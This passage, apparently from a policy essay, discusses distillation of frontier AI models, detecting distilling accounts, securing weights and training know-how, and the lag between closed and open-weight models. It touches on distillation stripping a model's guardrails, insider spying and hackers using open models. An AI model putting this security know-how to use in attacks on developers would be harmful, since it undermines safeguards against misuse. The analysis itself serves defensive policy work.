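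The ministry has a point about double standards. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted, when questioned in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. But a common technique can break a supplier's terms of use, and the ministry's published remarks don't address the resellers or shared accounts.

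The agencies advise developers to detect suspicious accounts, make the answers those accounts receive less useful for training, and share what they learn with other developers, cloud companies and resellers. Help Net Security lists some warning signs, such as an account that runs day and night or reaches its maximum usage as soon as it opens. A developer could limit the depth of reasoning it shows a suspicious account, or switch the account to a weaker model without saying so.

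Many honest customers also run software all night. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a developer's million business accounts are distilling, and that its detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, and those customers would get worse answers without knowing why. The distillers would be better able to notice, because the agencies say distillers test the quality of the answers they receive.

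### What distillation copies

A company that wants to distil a stronger model prepares a large set of tasks, such as programming problems. It sends them to that model, keeps the answers that pass a check, such as programs that run correctly, and trains its own model to produce those answers. Reasoning is especially valuable because the new model learns very little from the answer to a mathematics problem without the steps that lead to it.

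The new model learns behaviour in the areas that the tasks cover. The company doesn't get the original's weights, training data or design, or any answers that the developer's filters block. It also still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it. Moonshot could have learned a lot about programming from Fable 5, but it would have had much more trouble extracting the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for users of Mythos 5. A thief who stole the weights would have both the programming and the hacking abilities. However, programming skill also helps with finding software flaws, so filters can't separate the two completely.

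In an April memo that Axios covered, White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation can remove the original model's guardrails. The company that trains the distilled copy decides which refusals to teach it.

Limits on outgoing data can't stop distillation, because the developer sells the same answers that a distiller trains on. Suppose a company collects 10 billion tokens in a year, or about 40 gigabytes of text, to train its own model. The public service in the earlier example, with a billion users, sends out a trillion tokens a day, so the company would receive about 0.003% of the service's yearly output. At 5 cents per thousand tokens, ten times the 2024 running cost given earlier, the company would pay $500,000.

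It is harder to establish how much the six companies gained from this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is about an eleventh of its highly uncertain estimate for GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier and scored only slightly better on tests. The trend in algorithmic efficiency would account for only about a 1.6-fold reduction in computing between the two models. Distillation may explain much of the remaining difference, but so could better methods at Moonshot or heavy preparation for the tests.

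DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is weaker evidence of low-cost AI development than it looks. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek said the figure excluded its earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million. So even a company that distils on a large scale seems to need a great deal of its own money and equipment.

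### Protecting know-how

Rivals can also copy the methods that produced a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts to extend RAND's scale from weights to algorithmic insights. They list 44 attack vectors and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker.

ISL1 and ISL2 consist of ordinary good practice, which many frontier developers may already follow. At ISL3, a company formally classifies its information, divides its networks, checks its suppliers and runs a programme against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might have to work in isolated, shielded rooms, undergo vetting to government standards, and accept limits on where they travel and whom they talk to. A company may need government help to reach these levels.

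Each level adds protection for the weights, partly because a thief who has them can infer some of the insights used to build the model. But a company doesn't have to protect its weights and insights at the same level. If it thought spies were more likely to want the weights, it could protect those at level 4 and its insights at level 2. That would be cheaper than level 4 for everything, but spies could still learn how to build the next model.

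Know-how is harder to contain than weights because the same method usually exists in several forms. A recipe for training a model may be in a program, a design document and the memories of the 20 people who wrote it. Securing the program doesn't stop someone from taking documents, as Linwei Ding did at Google, or from remembering the recipe. Engineers also can't apply a method without learning it.

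Rivals can learn about some methods from the product itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Once one company sold such a model, its rivals could see that the idea worked and look for their own way to do it. However strong its internal security, the company could have prevented this only by keeping the model off the market.

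The experts rated spying through people, and exploiting weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. An amateur has little chance against a well-run server but can still listen to a careless researcher at a conference. RAND's central principle is therefore compartmentalisation, Groves's rule in the Manhattan Project, which means that as few people as possible know a whole method.

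A stolen method is useless to a terrorist group that lacks the chips to train a frontier model. Methods for improving a finished model are an exception, because a small team can apply many of them cheaply to downloaded weights.

### How long a stolen model keeps its value

A thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally good one is free to download. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch based the estimate on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

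For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. Each score is uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This test is generous to open models, and when Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

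Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows why the choice matters. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. On the stricter test, it was therefore at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew daily until a better open model appeared.

Epoch gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers prepare more heavily for the public ones, and closed developers don't release all of their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects objects that Epoch's index relies on simple test set-ups rather than the coding tools that models train with.

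Hacking ability matters more for proliferation than an average score. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, though significantly behind the strongest American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

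These lags are measured from a closed model's release, but a spy may steal the model earlier. Suppose he takes the weights three months before release, his engineers need a month to get them working, and an open model catches up six months after release. He can then use the stolen model for eight months before an open model matches it. If the developer never releases the model, the spy may have longer.

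### When a few months matter

The case that theft matters less is fairly strong for criminals and terrorists who can wait for open models to improve. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Open models are already dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. Perfect weight security at every American developer would not have prevented this.

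A short lag should also make an expensive theft less attractive to a state. If a state spent $1 billion, RAND's upper figure for a top-priority operation, to get a model eight months early, it would pay $125 million for each month gained. It might do better to give that money to its own developers. However, a spy who stays inside the targeted developer's systems can also copy the next model, which makes each month gained much cheaper.

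Defenders also need those months to repair their software. AISI warns that a shorter lag gives them less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A theft could remove that time. If Anthropic gives selected organisations six months to fix flaws before comparable models spread, a thief who has the weights on the first day can use them to exploit any flaw those organisations haven't fixed yet.

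The other reply is that a few months could matter far more once AI speeds up AI research. Algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold each year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold. Together, these trends give a 15-fold gain a year, or about 2.5-fold in four months. If AI made algorithmic progress ten times faster and computing grew as before, the gain in four months would be about 67-fold.

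That calculation is speculative. Research needs chips for experiments, so a tenfold increase in researchers' output may not produce tenfold progress. Anthropic doesn't think AI has doubled the pace of progress yet. But the calculation shows how a four-month lag could be a minor inconvenience in 2026 and decisive a few years later. A thief with enough chips could also use a stolen model capable of AI research to build the next one. So today's short lag is a poor reason to delay security that will take years to build.

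### Chinese developers hold back

The lag may not stay short, because it depends on companies choosing to publish. In November 2026, Luz Ding and Mark Anderson reported in Business Standard that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights in August, but first reviewed its security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems.

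The Chinese government has also been pushing for caution. In October its Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models that it considers "world-leading" could also face limits on their use abroad. The proposal is still a draft, so it is too early to tell whether the new caution will last. The companies also have their own reason to be careful, since the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

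Removing hacking material from a model's training helps, but Ding and Anderson quote the founder of a Chinese AI safety company who calls the method "not perfect". Further training may restore some of what the developer removed, and the companies' older models are still in circulation.

If the restrictions last, criminals and smaller states will wait longer for a free substitute, and stolen weights will keep their value for longer. The Chinese government would lose much less, because it could presumably still get Alibaba's best model from Alibaba. Measurements of open-weight models would then understate what China can do. Alibaba's flagship weights would also become worth stealing, because the public could no longer download them.

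### What merging would change

What Chinese companies publish doesn't depend on how many Western projects there are. Independent discovery doesn't directly depend on it either, since a researcher in Beijing can have the same idea whether the US has one project or five. Merging the leading American developers would therefore leave both routes open. One organization would then decide whether to publish their weights, but smaller American companies could still publish theirs.

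The risk of distillation depends partly on the number of projects. A distiller who loses access to one service can move to another, and the agencies say the Chinese companies try to copy the best features of each. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of shutting out a campaign, the chance that at least one failed to do so would be 67%. With a single seller, it would be 20%, and that seller could compare suspicious accounts without sharing customer data with rivals. Five developers could get some of that benefit by sharing intelligence, as the agencies advise. But selling access matters more than the number of sellers, because one merged project with a popular public service would still be distilled by anyone who could keep an account open.

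Having more projects makes it easier for know-how to spread in some ways and harder in others. With several companies, employees who change jobs take what they remember to rivals, and spies have more places to apply for work. A merger would end the movement between rivals but could let one insider learn nearly everything, as at Los Alamos.
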